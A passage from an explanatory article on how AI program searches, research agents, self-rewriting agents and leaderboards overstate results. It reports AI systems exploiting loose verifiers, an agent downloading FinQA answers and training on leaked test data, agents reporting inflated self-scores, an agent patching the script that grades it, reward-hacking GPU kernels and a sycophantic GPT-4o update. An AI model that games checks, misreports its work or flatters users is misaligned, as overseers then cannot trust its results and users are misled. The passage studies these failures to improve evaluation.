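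Keeping a configuration secret may not be enough if a model can guess it. Two of the held-out tests worked because the kernels had special code for grid sizes such as 256 and 1,024, and the tests used 192 and 1,536, which are not powers of two. AMD's *Evaluate kernels on held-out shapes* (2026) describes a similar test with private input sizes, but developers have to run it themselves after the search.

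### How many configurations a search needs

Tuning for particular configurations is a different kind of error from memory reuse. More timing runs don't remove either error, but testing on more configurations helps with tuning, because a program then has to work well on all of them. Gallego derives how many configurations would be enough to guarantee an accurate score.

Suppose a configuration's score lies between 0 and 1 and the harness tests every program on the same N randomly drawn configurations. After each round it reveals only whether the new program beat the old one. Each yes-or-no answer at most doubles the number of ways the search can continue, so k answers can lead to at most 2^(k+1) different programs. For any one program chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its average score is too high by more than r to exp(−2Nr²). Multiplying this by the number of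 possible programs and setting the result equal to an acceptable risk β gives

r = √( ((k + 1) · ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )

With ten rounds, three configurations and a 5% risk, r is 1.33. Scores cannot exceed 1, so this guarantees nothing. Reducing r to 0.1 would take about 530 configurations. The real harness also reported detailed timings, which give the search much more information to adapt to and raise the required number to about 67,000.

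These are worst-case figures, and 70% of the wins carried over even though the searches used only a few configurations. A separate held-out test takes much less compute than testing on thousands of configurations, because the search cannot adapt to results it never receives. The guarantee assumes that the harness scores each configuration correctly, so it does not cover memory reuse.

### Loopholes in mathematical searches

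AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary program search, has also looked for mathematical constructions, such as arrangements of points or functions with extreme properties. A program called a verifier checks that each construction meets the problem's conditions and scores it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon" in which the search exploited faults in this setup instead of finding real solutions. Some verifiers checked a condition at only a finite number of points when it had to hold everywhere. Others relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

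An invented example shows the problem with checking points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = −c · sin²(10πx)

equals zero at all 11 points, so it passes, although it falls to −c between them. If the score rewards a lower average value, the search can keep raising c. A finer grid only changes which function exploits it. With 1,001 evenly spaced points, replacing 10π by 1,000π has the same effect.

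Checking random points would expose this function almost immediately, but would often miss a function that is negative only in a narrow gap. If the gap covers a thousandth of the interval, 100 random points will all miss it about 90% of the time.

A more reliable repair uses a limit on how steep the function can be. If its slope never exceeds L in either direction and the checked points are a distance h apart, the function cannot fall more than L · h / 2 below its value at the nearest point. The verifier can therefore require

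f(x) ≥ L · h / 2 at every checked point

This proves that the function is never negative in the interval. In the example, L is 10πc and h is 0.1, so the function would have to be at least 1.57c at every point. It is zero at those points, so the verifier rejects it. The stricter test may also reject valid functions that come close to zero, but a finer grid reduces this problem without reopening the loophole.

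*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* concludes that the choice of verifier greatly affects the quality of the results, and calls for carefully designed evaluations. An exact verifier has an advantage over a test of running speed because it can prove that a construction meets the stated conditions, but those conditions may still not express what the mathematician wanted.

Random noise in the scores can also affect program searches. Google DeepMind researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read the internal activity of the language model Gemini. Scores for the same probe design varied between training runs, so the researchers averaged them over several random seeds.

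## AI agents that do machine-learning research or rewrite themselves

A program search improves one program at a time. A research agent has a broader job. Given a data set and a goal, it decides what kind of model to build, writes the training code, runs it, reads the results and tries again. It therefore runs the outer loop itself and often writes the code that scores its own candidates.

MLE-bench is the standard test for such agents. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate model for a given data set. The agent receives the task description and the training data, works for about a day, and submits predictions for test cases whose answers are hidden. The benchmark then places the agent on the competition's human leaderboard. The medal rate is the share of runs that would have won at least a bronze medal, and the percentile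 is the share of human entries that the agent beat.

### The submission an agent picks and the best one it made

An agent produces many possible submissions in a day and has to choose one. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) distinguishes two ways of choosing. (Its "harness" is the software around the language model, not the scoring code.) Self-selection picks the submission with the best validation score. Oracle selection picks the one with the best hidden test score, which no real agent could know. The difference between the two picks' test scores shows how much the agent loses by choosing on validation scores.

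In 2025 Edan Toledo and colleagues measured how much better their agent AIRA-dojo would do with oracle selection, which means choosing the final model by its test score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that oracle selection raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. The agents had already built better models than the ones they submitted.

Part of that gap is unavoidable, because the oracle also picks the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose an agent makes 16 submissions that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the test set has a noise of 0.5 points. The oracle's pick will score about 80.9% on average and the agent's own pick about 80%, even though all the submissions are equally good. The gap is therefore an upper limit on what better selection could gain.

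Brilliantov and colleagues measured the gap again with newer models. On 29 competitions, an agent that made a series of independent attempts and kept the best one fell 6.8 percentile points short of the oracle, compared with 1.9 points for an agent that worked in a single 24-hour session. The researchers suggest that an agent in a single session reuses the same validation code throughout, so its scores are comparable. An agent making separate attempts writes new validation code for each one, so a model scored on an easy validation split can beat a better model.

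Running several agents side by side made the choice harder. These are averages over 14 of the more informative competitions:

| Setup | Percentile, self-selected | Percentile, oracle | Medal rate, self-selected | Medal rate, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 66.5 | 69.3 | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| Three independent sessions | 67.8 | 71.8 | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Three sessions that exchange messages | 58.9 | 68.6 | 33.3% | 53.0% |

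The confidence intervals are several points wide, so the first two rows are practically tied. In the third row, the best available submissions were about as good as those from a single session, but self-selection missed many of them.

### How AIRA2 changed the scoring

AIRA2 is a research agent from Meta. It runs eight copies of a language-model agent at once, each with its own GPU, and keeps a shared population of solutions. Whenever a copy is free, the system picks an existing solution for it to improve, or sometimes two to combine. The chance of being picked depends on rank. With N solutions, the one ranked r gets a weight of

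(N − r + 1)^5

With ten solutions, the top-ranked one is picked 45% of the time and the second 27%. Only rank counts, so a solution with an absurdly high score is picked no more often than one that leads narrowly. But if the top score is false, almost half of the work still goes to that solution.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues list several reasons why earlier agents chose badly. Agents reported their own scores, so they could succeed in the search by reporting a good number. They used the same validation data to guide the search and to pick the final submission. Many agents drew a new random split for each candidate, which let weak solutions win by getting an easy split. The scoring code had bugs, and the software that read scores from an agent's output sometimes misread them.

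One bug occurred in an agent's solution to a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer, or whether the person will call it a tie. The solution used log loss, for which 0 is perfect and guessing one third for each outcome gives about 1.1. The code stored the correct outcomes as text, such as "winner_model_a", but listed the possible outcomes for the scoring function as the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned 0.0 for any predictions, and would have done so however large the validation set was. No later candidate could beat this score, so a search that relied on it would keep the solution permanently.

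AIRA2's remedy, called Hidden Consistent Evaluation, takes the scoring away from the agents. Before the search begins, the system divides the labelled data once, into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice. Every candidate faces the same split. A separate process computes the scores, and the agents see only the result for the search portion, never its labels. The researchers compared this with a version in which agents scored themselves, on 30 competitions. The table gives the average percentile:

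| Hours of search | Agents score themselves | Hidden Consistent Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| 24 | 56.8 | 71.8 |
| 72 | 56.3 | 76.0 |

The new scoring added 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72, although the paper's text gives gains of 13.0 and 18.4. With self-scoring, two more days of search brought no improvement. The medal rate after 72 hours was 61.1% with the new scoring and 47.5% without it.

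The researchers then tested whether reusing validation data had caused the problem. They selected the final submission using either the search portion, which had guided thousands of decisions, or the untouched portion. The results were almost the same, and test performance kept rising either way. The remaining gap to the oracle was about 4 percentile points. They conclude that evaluation noise, not memorized validation data, caused the decline that earlier studies called overfitting.

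The comparison is good evidence for the part about reuse, at least for searches of this length, but weaker evidence about the other causes. The new protocol fixed the splits, took scoring away from the agents and hid the labels all at once, so the gain of 15 to 20 points could come mostly from lucky splits, which are random errors, or mostly from misreported scores and bugs, which are systematic. Testing a version with fixed splits but self-reported scores would separate the two. The researchers also expect that true overfitting could still appear with more compute.

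### Answers that agents can find elsewhere

Hiding the labels inside the system does not help if the same labels are public. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks taken from recent research papers, and it beat the best published result on 11 of them. They then read the code of all the solutions. Six of the 11 were clean, with improvements of 6% to 29% over the published results, mostly in predicting the properties of molecules. The other five were not:

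| Task | How the agent got its score |
|---|---|
| FinQA (questions about financial reports) | Downloaded the answers and looked them up |
| SuperGLUE WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | Trained on a public file that contained the test cases |
| APPS (programming problems) | Used a model that had probably seen the problems in training |
| SICK (two tasks comparing sentences) | Used models already trained for nearly the same task |

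On FinQA the agent scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a published best of 0.78. It looked up answers in the downloaded file and used its trained model only for questions it could not find there. The SICK cases are milder, since choosing a suitable existing model is a normal part of the work, but the score reflects someone else's training. Nobody told the agent to take these shortcuts, and repeating the runs wouldn't have revealed them, because the downloaded answers are correct every time.

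MLE-bench has leaks of its own. Brilliantov and colleagues describe faults in four competitions, which the benchmark's maintainers have documented but not repaired, because a repair would invalidate results already on the leaderboard. One task leaves out molecular structures that competitors on Kaggle received. The other three include the answers in the files they give to the agent:

- In a task about finding structures in kidney images, the test folder contains the outlines that the agent is supposed to draw.
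- In a task about locating a phone, it contains the log of the precise receiver that supplied the true positions.
- In a task about recognizing gestures, the test recordings still carry their labels.

All four are among the 30 competitions used to test AIRA2. On the phone task, the main version of AIRA2 beat only 9% of human entries after 72 hours, so it evidently did not use the leaked log. But an agent that did use it would look excellent under both self-selection and oracle selection. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired the tasks before comparing their agent with others.

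### Why long searches may overfit little

AIRA2's results suggest that a research agent can consult the same validation data for days without much harm. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) offers an explanation. A search may involve hundreds of scores, but it usually produces a short recipe, such as a type of network, an optimizer and a batch size. A short recipe can hold little information about the quirks of particular validation examples.

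The mathematical argument counts recipes, much as Gallego's guarantee for kernel searches counts programs. Suppose that someone fixes a list of M possible descriptions before seeing the validation data, and that each description leads to one model. The score on each example lies between 0 and 1, and there are n validation examples. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to errors in both directions, with an acceptable risk δ, gives

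r = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

With probability 1 − δ, every model on the list then has a validation score within r of its true score, including the one the search chose, however it chose. r depends on the number of descriptions only through its logarithm, which is roughly the length of a description.

Bertran and colleagues applied this in two ways, using agents based on the language model Claude Opus and eight data sets, including census records, photographs and text for language modelling.

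In the first experiment, an agent searched with full access to its validation scores. Another copy of the model then compressed the winning strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent received only this prompt and the training data, and built a model from them. The fresh agent matched the original to within 5% at 38 of the 41 points where a search had found a new best model, so the strategies could be described briefly. One language-modelling recipe involved about 30 departures from the default settings, yet it still worked when compressed to 16 tokens and failed only at 8. With an empty prompt, the fresh agent did no better than the original agent's first attempt, so the prompts carried useful information.

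The formal guarantee for such prompts is weak. For a 32-token prompt, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 5,000 validation examples and a 5% chance that the bound fails, the bound r is about 20 percentage points. The guarantee also applies to the fresh agent's model, not the original one. The evidence here therefore comes from the successful reproduction rather than the bound.

In the second experiment, the agent was told after each submission only whether the new model beat the best so far. Bertran and colleagues adapted this mechanism from a 2015 proposal for leaderboards, and it greatly reduces the number of possible search histories that the error limit must cover. The search allowed 50 submissions and at most seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the history up to the seventh depends only on which of the remaining 49 submissions were the other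 six improvements, which allows about 14 million possibilities. With 5,000 validation examples, the error is guaranteed to be at most 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. A sharper version of the inequality lowered the limits to between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification tasks. The observed gaps between validation and held-out scores were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

On all eight data sets, agents with this one-bit feedback found models at least as good as those found by agents with full scores. Apparently the improvements that mattered were large enough to detect without full scores.

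### A search that was meant to overfit

Bertran and colleagues tested whether an explanation of why overfitting is rare could also be used to identify overfitting when it happens. They told agents to maximize validation accuracy at all costs and gave them the validation examples. For some tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels, which reward memorization. The agents did as asked, often by training on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result.

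These gains were lost under compression. A fresh agent with a 128-token prompt failed to match the validation score at each of the 38 checkpoints. It also failed at 6 of the other 64, and those failures would have been false alarms. A developer could use this as a test when no held-out data are left. However, the overfitting here was deliberately extreme, and the test would miss a gain that is 2% luck.

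The result also depends on the size of the validation sets. The eight tasks had at least 5,000 validation examples each, so random error was already small. With 16 examples, the same formula guarantees only that the error is at most 42 points at the first improvement, which is too loose to be useful. Hu and Tang found large inflation in prompt-rewriting loops with validation sets of that size, so the two findings don't conflict.

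*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) also tested agents that were not asked to overfit. Six research agents got the same 18 tasks and 100 experiments per run, and the benchmark's software kept the test data out of their reach. The average difference between validation and test improvement was 0.025 to 0.045, on a scale where 1 is the full range of the task's measure. The agents' average test improvement was 0.13 to 0.19, so the difference was 13% to 30% of that improvement. The difference is counted in both directions, so it includes ordinary noise and overstates how much the validation scores were inflated. Its size was not significantly related to a run's final performance.

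### Why the guarantee does not cover bugs

The counting argument bounds the gap between a model's validation score and the score it would get on unlimited new data under the same scoring rule. If the rule is wrong, as with the photograph classifier that earned credit for crashing, both scores are wrong, so the bound holds even if the model is bad.

In the log-loss bug, the broken function returned 0.0 on the validation data and would have returned 0.0 on any other data, so the difference between the two scores is exactly zero. The candidate also supplied its own scoring code, whereas the theorem assumes one fixed scoring rule for all candidates. Hidden Consistent Evaluation restores that condition but doesn't ensure that the fixed rule is correct.

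Reproduction from a short prompt has the same weakness. Memorized validation labels don't fit into 128 tokens, but instructions such as "return no answer for difficult photographs" or "download the answers" do, and a fresh agent could follow either one and reproduce the false score. A short description is evidence against overfitting to particular examples, but it doesn't rule out an exploit that works on every example, which is, if anything, easier to describe than a good model.

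Bertran and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Their argument requires that information about the validation data reach the model only through the prompt or the one-bit answers. This condition fails if the language model saw the data during its own training. They prohibited pretrained models on tasks where this was a risk, and note that using data collected after the language model's training would rule out the problem more reliably.

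### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In some systems, the candidates being scored are versions of the agent itself. The Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a benchmark score.

The system starts with a simple coding agent, a fixed language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, it picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the resulting agent on programming tasks and archives it if it runs and can still edit code. The system is more likely to pick agents with high scores and few descendants, but every archived agent has some chance of being picked.

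The archive guards against the lock-in that Hu and Tang observed, because it keeps the rivals of an overestimated agent available. But that agent still gets extra rounds because of its inflated score, and the reported result is still that of an agent selected for scoring highest.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Full tests are expensive, so each new agent was first tested on only 10 tasks, and the stronger ones were then tested on more. The later stages are essential because an agent can do well on 10 tasks by luck. If all 80 new agents had the same true success rate as the first, 20%, there would still be a 93% chance that at least one of them would solve at least 5 of its 10 tasks.

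Two reduced versions of the system did worse, one in which the original agent wrote all the changes and one without an archive. Luck can inflate their scores too, so it is unlikely to explain the full system's whole advantage. The improvements also carried over to other language models and benchmarks.

Self-rewriting adds a risk that more test tasks do not remove. An agent's code can produce part of the evidence that a harness relies on, such as a log of the commands the agent ran. If the harness checks the log to see whether the agent tested its work, a rewrite can raise the score by changing what gets logged. The harness is safer if it judges only the finished program and runs outside the code the agent can edit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could not change the archive or the rule for picking parents, and on Polyglot they never saw the results of the ground-truth tests.

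### Choosing research agents by hidden scores

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied self-rewriting to an agent that does machine-learning research. In their system, from the company Weco AI, the research agent searches for good solutions to a task, and a second search rewrites the agent and compares the versions.

Each version of the agent works on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed budget in dollars, so it cannot win by spending more. While working, it sees a public score for each solution. It then returns one solution per task, which the system scores on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score over all tasks and several runs. The system keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. An agent that picks solutions with inflated public scores gets a poor grade, so the second search rewards agents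 for choosing well.

The separation mattered because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public score. A search guided by public scores could have accepted them.

In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the best grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years got 0.749. Two repeat runs accepted two and four rewrites. However, the private grade is also used to select the agents. Srikanth and colleagues consider differences of 0.004 to 0.007 small compared with the variation between runs, and the average accepted gain was about 0.011, so some of the seven rewrites may have been accepted by luck.

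Held-out benchmarks give a fairer picture. AIDE47 and AIDE85 are the versions accepted at steps 47 and 85, the latter being the final winner:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | AIDE47 | AIDE85 | Human-developed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (algorithm contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-bench (percentile) | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| FML-bench (improvement) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
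| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

AIDE85 beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, by margins well above the noise on the first three. It clearly beat the human-developed agent only on ALE-Bench. On MLE-bench and FML-bench, the two agents scored within about one standard error of each other. The weather result comes from one task with three runs, but it is still notable because no selection task resembled it. AIDE47 did as well as AIDE85 on three of the four benchmarks, so most of the later rise in the grade did not carry over to those three.

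The gains also depended on the language model. On MLE-bench, the strongest model tested, Claude Fable 5, did not clearly perform better with AIDE85 than with the starting agent. There is also no evidence yet that the improved agents are better at improving agents. When AIDE47 did the rewriting, three runs ended with an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-developed agent did it.

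The search produced AIDE85, an agent with a rule meant to correct for the winner's curse. The rule lowers each candidate solution's score according to its distance from the median of the top candidates, to avoid choosing candidates that scored well by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the runs, they found that the rule had never changed a choice, because it keeps the candidates in the same order, as shrinkage does when all the scores are equally noisy. Several other rewrites made the agent prefer the second-best candidate or override near-ties, and the system rejected them all.

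### Less reward hacking, and a repaired scoring script

Srikanth and colleagues also checked whether selection had taught the agents to exploit their tests. They used GPU kernels from KernelBench, a benchmark whose faults make a high speedup hard to trust. The agents saw only each kernel's speedup in isolation. The researchers then used the kernels in training real neural networks. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel's isolated speedup was above 1.02 and, in training, the kernel either crashed or kept less than half of that speedup.

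The starting agent did this in 21 of 38 cases (55%), AIDE47 in 15 (39%) and AIDE85 in 12 (32%). The human-developed agent did it in 15 cases (39%), three more than AIDE85. The decline from the starting agent to AIDE85 is about two standard errors if the cases are independent, but they are not entirely independent, since some involve the same kernel in different networks.

The measure also counts an agent as not hacking when it fails to speed up a kernel at all, so a lower hacking rate does not by itself mean more real speedups. The rate also includes honest kernels that happen to suit only the isolated test. The result is still encouraging, because a search for higher scores could easily have pushed the rate up. One possible cause of the lower rate is an instruction that AIDE85 adds to every request for code, which reminds the language model that private data will decide the score. The researchers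 did not test which rewrite was responsible.

The private scoring script for one task had a bug that made it crash on all test cases if a single case failed. AIDE85 also added a patch that prevented this, which bears on how far to trust its grade. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it.

The repair could also raise the agent's own grade. Earlier versions lost all credit for a task when one case failed, while AIDE85 could keep the credit for the other cases, so part of its higher grade may come from the changed scoring rather than better research. The patch also shows that a candidate's code could affect how the harness scored it. If a rewrite had used the same access to raise its score falsely, the search would have counted it as progress. The four held-out benchmarks did not use that script, so they are better evidence of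 AIDE85's ability than the grade used to select it.

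## Choosing releases by user preference: Chatbot Arena and a GPT-4o update

In the cases so far, software scored the candidates. No program can determine which of two chatbot replies is more helpful, so developers also ask users which one they prefer and release the version that wins more often. When users' first impressions systematically favor the worse reply, collecting more votes cannot correct the error.

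Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by user votes. LMSYS, a research group with members from several universities, launched it in May 2023, and the site was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site had collected about 3 million votes by spring 2025. LMSYS's policy (2024) listed gifts as the project's only funding. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026.

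### From votes to ratings

A simple win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that estimates the strength of competitors from pairwise results. It gives each language model a rating and assumes that

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Equal ratings mean a 50% chance of winning, a 100-point lead means 64%, and a 400-point lead means 91%. The software chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If the opponents' ratings are known, a model's rating is the value at which its expected number of wins equals its actual number. For example, a model that wins 640 of 1,000 battles against opponents rated 1,200 gets a rating of about 1,300. With the same record against opponents rated 1,400, it would get about 1,500.

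Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, derive the random error in such a rating. After n votes against equally strong opponents, its standard deviation is

noise ≈ 347 / √n points

This comes to 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

The Bradley-Terry method assumes that the votes are a representative sample of each model's results. If a developer privately tests ten variants of a model and publishes only the one with the highest rating, the published votes break this assumption. Although each variant's votes were a fair sample, the developer selected the published votes for being favourable. Singh and colleagues point out that this inflates the published rating, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. Xu and colleagues' bootstrap correction for leaderboards cannot remove this inflation, because it uses only the published entries.

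### Counting the private variants

To find out how common private testing was, Singh and colleagues ran a script on the site from January to March 2025 and collected 5,864 battles. The script asked each unnamed model what it was and who had trained it. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the questions should not have affected the ratings.

The researchers attributed 64 private models to ten organizations, including 27 to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Another 16 Meta models appeared only on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. The researchers could not identify 14 further models.

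These counts rely on the models' replies about their identity, which can be wrong. For instance, replies from some of Arena's own experimental systems identified them as ChatGPT, and the researchers used the systems' names to reassign them. The 27 Meta models may also include different sizes or generations, so they were not necessarily 27 attempts at one release.

Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The researchers had no access to other companies' private ratings, so they could show that companies were able to publish only their best variant, but not how often a company chose a release that way or how many points it gained.

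### A simulated gain and a live test

Singh and colleagues estimated the possible gain by simulation. They created variants with an average rating of 1,200, simulated battles, fitted ratings to the results and recorded the highest one. The paper's summary box reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but the main text and an appendix report about 50 points from 20.

The formula for the winner's lead implies that, with 3,000 votes per variant, a 100-point gain from ten variants requires true ratings with a standard deviation of about 65 points. A 50-point gain from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of only about 26 points. The size of the gain therefore depends mostly on how much the variants' true ratings differ, which the researchers had to assume.

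The researchers also tested real models on the site. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena they were the same. One copy got a rating of 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

Both ratings had a margin of error of about ±21 points. If these are 95% intervals, each rating had a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models could easily differ by 17 points. On average, choosing the higher-rated of two identical models would inflate the rating by about 6 points.

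The researchers then compared two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. Their ratings were 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. This 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference. We would also expect a gap of about this size if variants' true ratings had a spread of 25 points, which is close to what the 50-point figure requires. But we can't reliably estimate the spread from one pair.

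### How much of the gain is luck

In an appendix to the paper, Singh and colleagues calculate that choosing the highest-scoring of 50 identical variants, each with 3,000 votes, produces a gain of about 18 points, all of it luck. Their approximation is too high for 50 variants, and the exact expected maximum gives about 14 points. When the variants' true ratings differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points, their estimate rises to about 56 points.

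The researchers call this larger gain bias too, and write that it never vanishes, however many votes the site collects. But most of it is a real difference between the variants. The shrinkage formula splits the expected gain from choosing the best of 50 variants like this:

| True spread of the variants | Winner's lead over the average | Real part | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 14 | 0 | 14 |
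| 10 points | 27 | 19 | 8 |
| 20 points | 47 | 43 | 4 |

As in Smith and Winkler's example, the inflation shrinks as the variants become more different, even though the total gain grows.

Whether the real part is a problem depends on how a reader uses the leaderboard. Someone choosing among released models benefits if each company has picked its best variant, but someone comparing companies' training methods can be misled if one company tried 27 variants and another tried one. In a second simulation by Singh and colleagues, a company whose models were weaker on average than a rival's still ranked higher, because it could test several variants while the rival submitted just one.

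### The operators' reply

Arena disputed the findings. It called the variance in the original simulation arbitrary and estimated the real effect of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It argued that larger gains have to come from better models, and that helping developers find their best model is a purpose of the site. Arena also pointed out that the intervals for the two identical models overlapped and that the researchers had left them out.

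The revised paper gives the intervals and describes a simulation that fits ratings to individual battles. Singh and colleagues kept their main conclusion. They regard 50 identical variants as unrealistic, since developers normally test versions that differ in training data or settings. The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck are close, at 11 and 18 points. They disagree mainly about whether being able to pick its truly best variant gives a company an unfair advantage.

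Arena also argued that selection bias soon disappears because new users keep voting. How soon depends on whether the old votes still count toward the rating. Suppose the winner's rating is 14 points too high after 3,000 private votes, and the site then adds 2,000 new ones. Three fifths of the inflation, or about 8 points, remains if all 5,000 votes count equally, and none remains if only the new votes count.

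The two sides also disagreed about whether the policy was secret. The 2024 rules allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a model, but did not mention testing several variants at once. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and inferred that Arena had told only some developers about the option. Arena replied that any developer could submit as many variants as its system could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. The absence of academic models fits either account, because university groups may have had few variants to test.

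### Learning what Arena users like

Private testing also gives developers data. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, the share of Arena prompts they received rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Many prompts recur, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

To see how useful such data could be, the researchers trained three copies of a language model with 7 billion parameters. Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They compared the results with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from Arena users, with another language model as the judge. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, served as a test of general knowledge:

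| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score fell slightly. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses no human votes and does not represent the live site. The experiment therefore does not show how much a live rating would rise, but it suggests that a model can improve greatly at answering Arena-style prompts without improving in general.

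### The Llama 4 variant

In April 2025 Meta released two models from its Llama 4 family, Scout and Maverick. A version of Maverick quickly ranked near the top of the leaderboard. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, one company had tested 27 private variants before making one public in second place. The full paper identifies the company as Meta.

The ranked model, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was different from the one people could download. Tsai's *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks* quotes a report by The Verge that Meta had disclosed the difference in fine print. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* recounts that Meta told The Verge the model was a chat-optimized version and that the company experimented with many variants.

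In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the site's operators wrote that Meta's interpretation of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized for human preference. They published more than 2,000 of the customized model's battles and added the downloadable version of Maverick to the site. That version ranked around 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

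The second-place and 32nd-place ratings are for different models, so the drop between them does not measure the optimizer's curse. Fresh votes for the experimental variant might well have kept it near the top. The high rating was misleading for anyone who downloaded Maverick, because it was for a model they did not have.

The Decoder reports that the variant's answers in the published battles were consistently longer, with more formatting and many emoticons. This style may have helped it win votes, but its answers may also have differed in content. Researchers could test the effect of style directly by showing voters the same answers with and without the extra length, formatting and emoticons.

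Without the private ratings, outsiders also can't tell whether Meta chose the experimental variant because it scored highest of the 27 or built it for the site from the start. Singh and colleagues' count and the gap between the two Mavericks are both well documented, but they don't show that picking the best of 27 caused the gap.

### What Arena requires now

Arena has since adopted stricter rules that address the Llama 4 problem. A company that wants a rating at launch for a model not yet generally available must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can test the model again. These conditions appear in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, and in a newer, undated version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

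The rules on private testing have changed less. Developers may still test several variants, and Arena still shares the results only with them. If a model's votes date from before its release, Arena marks the rating as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Arena said in its reply to the paper that it planned to require 2,000 fresh votes whenever a company tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rules apply to any number of variants, but they do not define "enough" or specify whether the private votes continue to count.

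Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private result permanently and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. The current rules include neither measure, so readers still cannot tell from a rating how many variants a company tried. New votes can correct a rating that was inflated by luck, but they cannot correct for voters preferring a style that other users would find unhelpful.

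### A ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, with a version chosen partly by user preference, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The release process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI reported no coding error in the tests it did have.

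OpenAI builds such an update by testing many small changes separately, combining the promising ones into one model and evaluating the result. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, stored memories about users and recent data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes give a thumbs-up to a reply because it agrees with them, so the new reward probably made the problem worse.

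Before the release, the evidence looked like this:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good |
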